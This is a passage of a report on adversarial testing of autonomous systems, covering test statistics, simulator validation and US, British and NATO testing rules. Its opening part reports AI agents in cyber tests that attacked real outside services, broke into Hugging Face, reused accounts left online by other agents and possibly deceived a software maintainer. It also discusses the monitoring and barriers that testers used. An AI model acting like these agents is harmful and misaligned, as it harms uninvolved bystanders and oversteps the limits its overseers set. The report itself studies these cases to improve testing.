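| Anthropic | A misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access; too little checking and monitoring | Halted cyber tests on 23 July; more monitoring of test records and closer checks on suppliers |
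| AISI | Persistent agents; hard and sometimes faulty tasks; open internet access; no monitoring designed for the test | Tighter network controls; monitoring that can block actions during a run; checks that tasks are solvable |

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The open connection was an operational failure, but it can't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company. It is encouraging that the internal model stopped on its own, though Anthropic rightly cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

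OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, its researchers improved that monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch an unfamiliar one.

### Keeping bystanders out of the test

The software maintainer was, in effect, a human defender in AISI's test, but had not agreed to take part and could not stop the run. Hugging Face's staff were in a similar position. Participants in the driverless truck test would know the risks and could end a run at any time. Testers of software agents owe other people the same protection, including people they never intended to involve.

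OpenAI found that the instructions and controls used in its public products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. But testers who want to measure an agent's full ability often remove such restraints. They then need a barrier that works whatever the agent tries to do, much as the Watchdog keeps a drone inside its range whatever the autonomy software commands. The barrier has to cover every shared service the agent can use, and testers should check it before each set of runs. Someone with the authority to stop the run also needs to watch it live.

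Testers can take some simple precautions. They can give fictional companies addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing. They can tell the agent which systems are out of bounds and give it a way to report that a task is impossible. They can also wipe the range between runs. In AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online, and RAND saw one model build on another's progress. Such runs are not independent, so their success rate may reflect what the first agent left behind.

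Cutting off internet access makes a test less realistic, because a human attacker would use the internet. Testers can partly make up for this by putting copies of useful websites inside the range. To test whether an agent will try to deceive a software maintainer, they can recruit people to play the maintainers on a copy of a code-sharing site, where the agent's messages reach nobody else.

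## What can the results of such tests prove?

A single run can prove that a system has a weakness, as when an opponent stops a driverless truck by parking a van across both lanes. If the van fails to stop the truck, the testers learn something about how the truck handles that tactic but almost nothing about tactics that nobody tried.

A failure proves that a system has a weakness only in the environment where the failure occurred, but testers can check whether the weakness exists elsewhere by trying to reproduce the failure there. They have no equally direct way to show that a weakness does not exist, so they have to rely on statistics.

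### What 59 successful runs show

Suppose the truck fails in a fraction p of all runs, and the result of one run has no bearing on the next. The chance of n runs without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the failure rate were 5 per cent, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9 per cent. Testers who see no failures in 59 trials can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. If many teams applied this rule to trucks that really failed 5 per cent of the time or more, fewer than one team in 20 would pass its truck by mistake.

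Stronger claims require many more runs. Supporting a limit of 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a failure. If the truck fails once, the testers need 93 runs in total to support the 5 per cent limit.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions the testers sampled. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the failure rate of an automated vehicle as the probability that it fails in a scenario picked at random from those it will meet in service. For civilian cars, traffic records can give a rough idea of that mix. An enemy can change the mix, so 59 successes against roadblocks don't show how often the system would fail against decoys.

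Testers may need a different mix of runs to find faults than to measure a rate. Suppose they have 100 runs and sort the truck's possible situations into ten types, and a fault affects a tenth of the situations within one type. If that type makes up 1 per cent of real missions, 100 runs drawn at random from real missions have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault, while ten runs of each type have about a 65 per cent chance. If the type makes up half of real missions, the chance rises to more than 99 per cent for random runs but stays at about 65 per cent for the even split. Zhao and colleagues conclude from a similar analysis that neither approach is always better.

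In a study of large IBM software systems, more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing such a fault hardly improves an ordinary product. But an enemy who learned how to trigger it could do so every day, so military testers have more reason to fix it than a car maker does.

### Why 30 fights may count as eight

The 59-run calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and runs against people usually aren't. A pilot has habits, a level of skill and a favourite way to attack, so two fights against the same pilot tend to have more similar results than two fights against different pilots.

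Statisticians measure this likeness with a within-pilot correlation, ρ. It is 0 if fights against the same pilot are no more alike than any others, and 1 if every fight against a given pilot ends the same way. When each pilot flies m of the n fights,

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With 30 fights split among three pilots and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 30 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 8. The 30 fights carry roughly as much information about the average result as eight independent ones would. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption for this example, but the pattern is the same for other values:

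| Pilots | Fights each | Total fights | Effective sample (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 19 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 10 |

With three pilots and this correlation, the effective sample size cannot exceed ten, no matter how many fights they fly. Recruiting a fourth pilot would increase it more than hundreds of extra fights with the same three.

If the drone won all 30 fights and the fights were independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate would be just under 10 per cent. If correlation between the fights reduces the effective sample to eight, the limit is about 31 per cent. This conversion is rough. When the drone wins every fight, testers also cannot estimate the correlation from the results, because the results do not vary. They have to take a value from earlier trials or report the limit for several values.

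A thousand runs against one learned computer opponent, like a thousand against one human pilot, sample only that opponent's habits. Testers can train several computer opponents from different random starting points and treat each as a separate pilot.

### Opponents who learn

The effective-sample formula still assumes that the order of the runs makes no difference. If the opponent is learning, the system's chance of success falls from run to run. Suppose a group of pilots each make ten attempts against two drones, and the drones succeed at these rates:

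| Attempts | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95% | 70% |
| 3–4 | 90% | 70% |
| 5–6 | 75% | 70% |
| 7–8 | 50% | 70% |
| 9–10 | 40% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

Drone A is the better choice for a single surprise mission, and drone B for a long war against an enemy who studies it. A report that gave only the averages would hide this difference, because both drones average 70 per cent. The average is also a poor guide to drone A's next result, which will probably be 40 per cent or worse.

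A system's success rate can fall during a test because its opponents are learning to beat it, but it can also fall for other reasons, such as a rising wind or a worn part. Testers can check whether learning is the cause by bringing in a few new opponents near the end. If the new opponents do about as badly as the first group did at the start, learning probably explains the fall.

Instead of a single average, testers could report several measures that keep this information:

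- **Attempts until the first exploit.** An exploit here is a tactic that beats the system repeatedly, so one lucky win doesn't count. Testers should also record how long the opponent had prepared.
- **Success by attempt number**, as in the table above, with the number of opponents still taking part at each stage. Otherwise the curve may change just because the weaker opponents went home.
- **Severity.** A truck that arrives ten minutes late and a truck that the enemy drives away are both failures, but a commander would want to know how many there were of each.
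- **Transfer.** Testers give a written description of the exploit to people who have never faced the system and count how many can repeat it. A trick that only one gifted pilot can perform is less of a threat than one that works for anybody.

The median number of attempts needed to find an exploit depends on how testers count opponents who never find one. Suppose 12 people have ten attempts each at stopping an autonomous truck. Seven find an exploit, on attempts 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and five don't find one. If the testers leave out those five, the median is 5 attempts, which makes the truck look easier to beat than it is. If they count them as "more than 10", the median is 8.5.

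### Does the simulated vehicle behave like the real one?

Most of the runs in a large test programme are simulated, so their value depends on whether the simulated vehicle and the simulated enemy behave like the real ones. The vehicle is much easier to validate, because testers can run the same scenario in the simulator and on a range and compare the results.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Apollo. They built a detailed digital copy of part of a test site in Concord, California. In their scenario, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the pedestrian hesitated. The car failed if its centre came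 within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's.

The car failed about 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests. The team then chose seven cases to repeat on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. In simulation, the car had failed two of these cases, passed three that lay close to failures, and passed two comfortably.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
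|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Passed, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed comfortably | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Fremont and colleagues conclude that simulation is good at finding cases worth running on the track, and the results support this. Five unsafe runs out of eight is far more than anyone would expect from cases picked at random. But five out of eight is an imprecise estimate of how often simulated failures are real. Even if the eight runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 91 per cent.

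The one run that passed in simulation but was unsafe on the track deserves as much attention. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. Simulated passes outnumbered simulated failures by about 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among the passes could account for most of the real failures. Zhao and colleagues point out that a false alarm in simulation may be tolerable, whereas a hazard that the simulation misses can be catastrophic. The sample truck test therefore repeats some simulated successes on the range.

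Comparing the paths as well as the outcomes showed that the results differed because the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one. The simulator may have modelled a slight uphill slope poorly. In repeated track runs of a single case, the closest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres. Fremont and colleagues judged the simulation too inaccurate to guarantee anything about the real car without track tests.

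The study also shows how much work validation takes. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. With so few live runs, testers should write down the simulator's predictions beforehand, so that they can't adjust the simulator to fit the results and then count the fit as a successful prediction. The Department of Defense advises comparing the spread of live and simulated results as well as their averages. A simulated car that always stopped five metres away could match the average of a real car that stopped anywhere between one and nine metres away, but not its spread.

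### How close is close enough?

Zhao and colleagues suggest a formal rule under which testers accept a simulator only if they are at least 95 per cent confident that the simulated and real failure rates differ by less than a set tolerance. In their invented example, the tolerance is two percentage points, and a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The estimates are only 1.15 points apart, but the calculated confidence is 83 per cent, so the simulator fails.

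Doubling the simulated runs to 4,000 raises the confidence only to 91 per cent, even though the new runs happen to bring the two rates closer together. About 86 per cent of the random error in the first comparison came from the 500 road runs, and more simulated runs cannot reduce that part.

Zhao and colleagues warn that real and simulated tests may have similar failure rates but find very different failures. They also note that when failures are rare, a small sample of real tests will usually contain none. A simulator that produces no failures will then match that sample's failure rate exactly, even if it cannot represent the dangerous cases.

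### Does the simulated enemy behave like the real enemy?

The dummy in California followed a straight path at a fixed speed. It could not react to the car or change course on its own, so the study cannot show whether a simulated opponent behaves like a person.

Testers can check some parts of an enemy model against intelligence reports and captured equipment, which may show the speed of an enemy drone or the range of its radar. The choices its crews make are harder to check, because records of past battles may be few, secret or out of date, and they describe fights against older equipment. Nobody can have data on how an enemy reacts to a new autonomous truck before the enemy has encountered one.

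Testers can compare a simulated enemy with a red team, the people playing the enemy, by having both attack the same truck from the same starting positions. They can then compare which tactics each chooses, how long each persists and what each does after a failure. A good match shows that the simulated enemy behaves like the red team, but the red team may share the testers' assumptions about the real enemy.

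A sensible response is to use several enemy models based on different assumptions. If the truck gets through against a cautious enemy, a reckless one and one that knows its software, the conclusion depends less on guessing the enemy's character. If it fails against only one of them, intelligence staff know to investigate whether the real enemy resembles that one. In either case, the testers can say how the truck performed against opponents with certain knowledge, equipment and permitted moves, but not how likely it is to beat the real enemy.

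### Combining many simulated runs with a few live ones

Suppose a truck succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulated runs and 28 of 40 live runs. Pooling the runs gives 928 successes in 1,040, or 89 per cent. This is a bad estimate because the simulated runs far outnumber the live ones, and the live success rate was only 70 per cent. For this reason, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sim2Val* against treating simulated data as equivalent to real data.

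A better method uses pairs. The testers repeat each live run in the simulator and measure how far the simulator is off:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (live score − simulated score) over the pairs.

If the truck succeeds in 35 of the 40 paired simulations, the simulator overstates the success rate by 87.5 − 70, or 17.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 90 − 17.5 = 72.5 per cent. The large simulated sample reduces random error, and comparing the pairs removes the simulator's bias.

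Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They had 60 paired trials and hundreds of extra simulated ones. The benefit depended on how well the simulator predicted individual results:

| Control software | Correlation between paired results | Live trials saved |
|---|---|---|
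| Trained for one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, three starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

In the last case, the robot did well from all three starting positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences in its performance. The team also reused its simulated objects to produce up to 50,000 runs, but its main method gained almost nothing beyond the first 5,000.

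Luo and colleagues derive a similar limit for a related method. Even with unlimited simulation, testers need 1 − r² times the original number of live runs to reach a given precision, where r is the correlation between live and simulated results. At a correlation of 0.9, they need 19 per cent as many live runs. At 0.3 they need 91 per cent, a saving that hardly justifies building a simulator. Badithela and colleagues object that methods of this type don't guarantee their stated confidence when the live sample is small, as it usually is in military testing.

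The correction also depends on how testers choose the pairs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the same approach to robot manipulation, picks the scenarios for live testing at random. Military testers often pick scenarios that look dangerous. This helps them find weaknesses, but the resulting correction fits the dangerous scenarios and may be wrong for the rest. Testers who want both to find weaknesses and to get a correction that holds across all scenarios need some live runs picked for danger and some picked at random.

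None of these robots faced an opponent, and a human opponent makes it much harder to pair real and simulated runs. Badithela and colleagues could give the real and simulated robots the same random seed, but a seed can't control what a person does. If a pilot turns left in the live run and the simulated pilot turns right, the two runs have little in common beyond their starting position. The correlation between them would probably be low, and the saving small.

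Testers can also use Bayesian methods, starting with a belief about the success rate based on earlier evidence and updating it with each new result. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023) describes work on using such methods to combine contractor, developmental, live-fire, simulated and operational test results. In one simple version, testers count each simulated run as a fraction of a live one. If each of the truck's 1,000 simulated runs counts as 0.02 of a live run, they add 18 successes in 20 runs to the 28 in 40, giving an estimated success rate of about 77 per cent. If each counts as 0.1, the estimate is 84 per cent.

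The result therefore depends largely on the fraction, which somebody has to choose. The paired runs can guide that choice. Testers should also report the result for several fractions, including zero, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion depends on the simulator.

### What changes after an update

The 59 successful runs are evidence only about the version of the software that made them. After an update, the count starts again unless the testers can show that the change could not have affected the result. They may be able to show this for a new display that is not connected to the driving software. It is much harder for a retrained neural network, because training adjusts many connected values at once and can alter behaviour in situations where the engineers intended no change.

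Testers can begin with regression testing, which repeats old tests to see whether anything has become worse. They should compare the results scenario by scenario, because the total number of failures can stay the same even when new ones appear. Suppose both the old and new versions fail in 50 of 1,000 simulated scenarios. The update may have changed nothing, or it may have fixed 40 failures and introduced 40 others that an enemy could exploit.

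After the software changes, the testers need to bring back some of the human opponents. They also need new live pairs, because the simulator may be more or less accurate for the new software than it was for the old.

Some statistical models extrapolate from a steady improvement in software as engineers fix its faults. Zhao and colleagues caution that these models can occasionally be seriously wrong, even for a system on which they have generally been accurate.

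Test evidence can also become outdated even if the system stays the same, for example if the enemy buys a new jammer or the army moves its trucks from desert to forest. The Department of Defense recommends continuing validation, in which onboard monitoring software and checks after each mission confirm that conditions are still within the range for which the AI's models are valid. It also accepts weaker evidence about the autonomy software when a validated runtime monitor is in place, which is reasonable for the safety limits the monitor enforces.

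### When have testers done enough?

The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could meet "billions to trillions" of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, enemies and friendly forces. It argues for experimental design, which means choosing a set of runs that reveals as much as possible about the effect of each factor. For example, testing every combination of seven factors with two settings each, such as day or night and wet or dry ground, takes 128 runs. A well-chosen set of 16 can estimate the main effect of all seven, because every run provides information about every factor. Testers can then use the results to choose the next runs.

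A 16-run design is much more efficient than repeating a favourite scenario or changing one factor at a time. But testers may be unable to tell some combined effects, such as a sensor failing only at night on wet ground, from others. An adaptive opponent will look for such combinations.

A bigger objection is that testers, like the search algorithms, can vary only the factors that somebody has listed. The Department of Defense acknowledges that testing is harder when planners have not identified all the relevant conditions, and that some machine-learning components have no physical model from which to predict their behaviour. Engineers know that speed, height and temperature matter for a conventional missile, but no designer of a robot that detects people would have listed "inside a cardboard box" as a factor before the Marines tried it. Free play can reveal a missing factor, and testers can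 then use a designed experiment to measure how much it matters.

Covering every planned combination isn't enough reason to stop testing, either. Zhao and colleagues point out that coverage measures how much of the plan the testers have completed and can't be converted into a probability of failure. They want the decision to stop to depend on how much remaining risk the people responsible will accept.

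If testers check their results after every run and stop as soon as the figures look good enough, an ordinary 95 per cent confidence limit will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a way to combine simulated and live results that keeps the limit valid no matter when testing stops. The method estimates the average performance of a fixed system, so it would not suit a series of runs in which the opponent keeps improving.

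In free play, testers can estimate how likely opponents are to find new ways to win. Suppose opponents have beaten the truck 40 times, and six of those wins each used a tactic seen in no other win. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard method, puts the chance that the next win will use a new tactic at about 6 ÷ 40, or 15 per cent. If the figure falls to 1 or 2 per cent, more sessions with similar opponents will probably add little. The estimate doesn't cover opponents with different skills or equipment, so a low figure among convoy drivers would be a reason to bring in radio engineers before ending the test.

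## What do the rules require, and where does practice fall short?

US military rules require testers to include an enemy, but they don't specify how freely that enemy may act, and they cover some autonomous systems better than others. British and NATO guidance is more general. Civilian vehicle rules address hacking but barely cover people who interfere with a car on the road.

### Directive 3000.09 and adaptive enemies

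The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in American weapons. The original 2012 version called for rigorous testing to "ensure" that these weapons would work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The revised *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that they will do so, and adds that the adversaries should be "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

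In notes published by CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, Paul Scharre calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". It is also more realistic, because tests can't rule out a weakness to untried tactics. But the directive sets no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. The department's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing advises teams to write down how much risk they will tolerate before a system enters service, which would at least stop them from lowering the standard after a bad result.

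A red team can cite the wording on countermeasures to ask for decoys and jamming as well as clever manoeuvres. However, a project manager could use the word "practicable" to exclude any tactic that sounds far-fetched, as somersaulting for 300 metres towards a robot probably would have before the Marines did it.

The directive covers weapons but not unarmed vehicles or software for operations on computer networks, so a driverless supply truck or a hacking agent does not have to meet its standard. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the official in charge of the policy said the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement. The department also set up a working group, which includes a representative of the operational test office, to advise on reviews of autonomous weapons before development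 and again before fielding.

### What the survivability manual adds

*DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024) applies to almost everything the Department of Defense buys, with or without a human operator. It covers survivability, which includes avoiding attack, withstanding it and recovering afterwards. The manual describes two kinds of test. In a cooperative test, specialists attack the system openly to find its weak points, often one component at a time. In an adversarial test, opposing forces imitate the enemy during a mission, and testers examine how the system and the unit using it respond.

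The manual requires operational testers to represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action" where these apply. Including the most dangerous actions is a good rule, but "validated" presumably means that intelligence staff have endorsed the action beforehand. Opponents limited to endorsed actions can't use a tactic they have just devised, so the requirement for opposing forces doesn't guarantee free play.

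The manual is most specific about attacks on computers. Testers must use a cyber red team that meets the department's standards, and they must include cyber defenders. It gives much less detail about the people who play the enemy in aircraft, in vehicles or on foot.

The rules may also let a team retrain a drone's software, repeat the tests of its components and never test it against an opposing force again. The manual lists the activities a project must repeat for each acquisition decision, such as a decision to start production. The list includes cooperative tests and regression tests, but whether a project repeats its adversarial tests depends on its "pathway", the procurement route it follows. The manual does call for new survivability evaluations as systems and threats change, so testers have grounds to request new adversarial tests.

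Testers may also use "white cards", which stand for events too expensive or impractical to stage. For example, they might use a card to tell a crew that an attack has disabled its navigation. This tests how the crew reacts, but not whether the attack would have worked. An autonomous vehicle can't react to a card, so testers have to insert the fault into its software or imitate it some other way.

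### The manual on AI leaves out the newest kinds

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, such as pictures of tanks tagged "tank". It does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, but the department plans to extend it to both once test procedures for them have matured.

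Both AlphaDogfight programs that beat fighter pilots used reinforcement learning, and the agents that attacked networks in AISI's tests used generative AI. The AI manual's detailed procedures therefore exclude several of the systems for which an adaptive opponent matters most. These systems must still comply with the survivability manual, and with the directive if they are weapons. The exclusion isn't clear-cut, because the AI manual also calls for test plans to allow for "hallucinations", a fault its glossary describes as generated content.

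For the systems it does cover, the manual makes several useful demands:

- Live-fire testing has to include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction, along with other techniques for defeating AI.
- Testers have to hold back an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those used in training.
- Test plans have to state when engineers retrain the models, and whether they do so during the test itself.
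- Testers have to watch for changes in the data a system meets in service, and support ways of returning it to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The manual's glossary defines two of the attack terms, extraction and interrogation, poorly. In computer security, extraction usually means copying a model, or recovering its training data, by sending it many queries. The glossary defines it as using AI to retrieve information from data, which is an ordinary use of AI, not an attack. It defines interrogation almost as broadly, as questioning an AI system to obtain information. Under these definitions, a contractor could technically meet the requirement with a harmless demonstration.

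The rule on hidden test data could usefully extend to opponents. Developers can tune their software to a red team whose habits they know, just as they can to test images they have seen. KataGo's defenses stopped the old attack but failed against a newly trained one. Testers could keep a few human or learned opponents hidden from the developers until the final test.

Under the manual, testers should also use LVC environments to explore failures safely. They should concentrate validation on how faithfully the environment represents the system under test and its surroundings. This validation guidance does not mention the enemy's behaviour, which is harder to validate.

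### Which of these rules still apply

Both manuals took effect on 9 December 2024. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported in June that the president had directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg report, a presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive may therefore already have changed.

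That period ended in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued a new directive, or whether any new text keeps the words about adaptive adversaries. The status of the two manuals in late 2026 is also unclear.

The requirement will matter more if people make fewer of the decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another version of the Bloomberg report, says that targeting doctrine revised in April describes possible systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human remained "in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that its AI did not select or strike targets by itself.

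### Britain, Europe and the public road

Britain's main directive on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, dates from November 2024. It gives defence organisations duties on ethics, safety and assurance throughout a system's life, and requires them to name senior officers responsible for AI. It mainly specifies who must be satisfied with a system and on what grounds, and appears to leave the choice of test opponents to each project.

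NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, commit members to test the safety, security and robustness of AI within well-defined uses. Its revised AI strategy of 2024 aims for a network of test facilities across the alliance. Neither includes instructions for running tests against a thinking opponent. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It requires high-risk civilian systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including poisoned training data and misleading inputs. Most of the Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

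The closest civilian equivalent for cars is United Nations Regulation 155, which the EU, Britain and Japan apply. Manufacturers must assess the risk of cyber attack, build in defences and test whether they work, and the approval authority checks the result. The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite navigation messages, so it requires some testing against deliberate interference. But it leaves the method largely to the manufacturer and concentrates on the car's electronics and communications.

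Neither UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, nor the US federal safety standards and cyber security guidance require a track test in which a person, free to choose tactics, tries to stop, divert or confuse a driverless car, for example by stepping into the road. The UN regulation includes tests in which another vehicle cuts in, but that vehicle follows a set path. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal standards, and the cyber security guidance is voluntary. People who try to trap a vehicle are less common on public roads than on a battlefield, but they exist, and a delivery company might worry about them more than about hackers.

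### The guidebook's human opponents arrive late

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook covers the stage when engineers can still change a design cheaply. It offers advice and "is not a directive". It defines adversarial testing as using "simulated adversary forces and AI", and recommends attacking the system repeatedly from different directions, making the "adversary AI" realistic, and checking that each layer of defence works.

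The section cites only one paper for further help, a 2018 study by Tuncali and colleagues in which the simulated pedestrian was not an enemy. It sets out no procedure for human opponents, so a test director would not learn how to recruit them, how much to tell them about the system, how many attempts to give them or who may overrule them.

Red teams appear in the next section, on testing after the armed forces have accepted a system. The department has good reasons to keep testing at that stage, but they don't justify waiting until then to test against a human opponent. After delivery, the enemy may find a weakness before testers do, and it may affect hundreds of vehicles, whereas fixing it during development may require changing only one prototype.

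The guidebook also describes "experimentation", early testing that looks for unknown behaviour instead of checking a specification. Plans can have open aims, such as exploring what a system does in adversarial conditions, and the criteria for success can change along the way. Free play against human opponents fits this description well. But while the department says developers, testers and operational users should work together on these experiments, it doesn't list anyone to play the enemy.

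A project that followed both the guidebook and the survivability manual might therefore not test its system against a human opponent until operational testing, when most of the design is fixed.

### What testers asked for in 2023

At a workshop in August 2023, American testers had already called for more adversarial testing of autonomous systems. They left some questions about live test environments unanswered, including how to bring in live agents. They also claimed that no national test range was ready or willing to test full autonomy realistically.

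Whether the claim holds depends heavily on what "realistically" means. Ranges had let autonomous aircraft fly before 2023, with TACE's Watchdog at Edwards and with safety pilots in the X-62A, but they controlled the conditions so carefully that an opponent had little freedom. The claim is plausible if it refers to free play against a fully autonomous vehicle, but too broad if it means that ranges refused to fly autonomous systems at all.

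These difficulties were not new, since a 2010 roadmap for testing uncrewed systems had already listed seven gaps. Testers have since made progress on two technical problems. They can now present simulated opponents to a real aircraft in flight, as the Navy did at Point Mugu in December 2025, and use a runtime monitor to keep an unpredictable aircraft inside the test range. They have also flown autonomous fighters against crewed ones, closer together than many range managers would once have accepted.

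They have made less visible progress on testing against active opponents. The public accounts of those flights don't show that a pilot was free to look for a weakness and return with a better attack. Companies still have few places to test-fly under jamming, and AISI's published results on undefended cyber ranges show that software testers face a similar shortage of active opponents.

### Why free opponents are rare

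Range staff have good reasons for caution. The department's guidebook points out that when no person controls a vehicle continuously, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to its designers, developers and testers. In one case it describes, experts used system-theoretic process analysis to examine plans to fly an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. This method identifies how each command could become dangerous if it is given too early, too late, for too long or not at all.

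After the aircraft had passed the compulsory airworthiness and safety processes, the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. In some cases it was unclear how control should pass between software and people, and the manoeuvre meant to make that handover safe might have been unsafe. A human opponent would also deliberately push the aircraft towards its limits. The case supports more preparation before free play, but it also shows that a careful team can find and fix such problems before anyone flies.

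Cost is a related obstacle, because repeated attacks wear out vehicles. The guidebook warns that testers may need extra ones, and suggests working up through stand-ins, from a foam hobby aircraft to a TigerShark drone and then the X-62A. An opponent can crash into a foam aircraft without ending the programme. Foam aircraft would therefore make early free play affordable for testing decisions, such as which intruder a drone chases, but they wouldn't show how the final aircraft turns or what its radar detects.

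Skilled opponents are also scarce, and the rules limit who can serve as one. Manual 5000.99 requires the National Security Agency to certify red teams that test on the department's networks, and the armed services to certify teams that carry out electronic warfare. Certification is sensible for people who could disable real equipment, but it also creates a queue and may exclude gifted amateurs like those who repeated the attack on KataGo.

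Secrecy further limits the choice of opponents. Realistic opponents need intelligence about the enemy and knowledge of the system under test, and both are often classified. If only a small group has clearance, the same people may attack one system after another, and their habits will shape all the results. Secrecy also prevents other testers from learning which attacks worked.

Testers know least about enemy AI. The survivability manual lists AI-based threats among those a test may need to represent, and the guidebook calls for realistic adversary AI. Neither document provides a model of such AI, and an overnight software update could change how an enemy drone chooses targets.

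Contracts can be the most avoidable obstacle. To represent an enemy who has stolen the software, a red team needs a copy of it. The AI manual tells test organisations to seek contract terms that give them the training data, the model's design and trained parameters, and access to the developer's computing environment. It also obliges the programme manager to make the relevant data and models available to the test team. These provisions are strong if officials write them into the contract at the start. Otherwise, the company can later refuse access or charge for it, and the red team has to attack the system without inside access.

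### A smaller test office

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, wrote both manuals and reviews the test plans of major programmes. The survivability manual requires test organisations to send DOT&E their final plans at least 30 days before a test. DOT&E staff can therefore question a plan that has no opponent or doesn't allow the opponent to win.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from more than 90 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require, and that the cuts would help the department field weapons faster. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

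Critics, including Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee important programmes properly. The concern is greater for autonomous systems, which need frequent tests after updates and reviewers who understand machine learning as well as weapons. But officials had reasons to look for savings. A year earlier, the Pentagon had asked the Defense Science Board (2024) to recommend how to make testing more efficient and its oversight offices more effective. A smaller office could concentrate on the riskiest programmes, but it would have less time to examine each plan and less help with the statistics.

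By late 2026 the Pentagon was giving much of the work on autonomous systems to newer organisations. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memo that Hegseth issued on 30 September, meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The article lists a small Pentagon office for uncrewed systems as the office to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment.

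A Senate committee has separately proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests. Putting testers close to the troops should help them learn quickly and find people who know the enemy's tactics. But the organisation that wants to deploy a system would also be judging whether it is ready. This makes an independent check more important while DOT&E has fewer people to provide it, and it is not clear how the smaller office would fit in. The new command was still at the planning stage on 2 December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

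### Field first or test first

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also causes deaths. In his September 2026 memo on defences against drones, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials are to grant interim or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and to reuse earlier test results for commanders who face the same threat. Reuse saves time on repeated safety reviews, but it is less suitable for adversarial results, because an enemy who has learned to beat the equipment is no longer quite the same threat.

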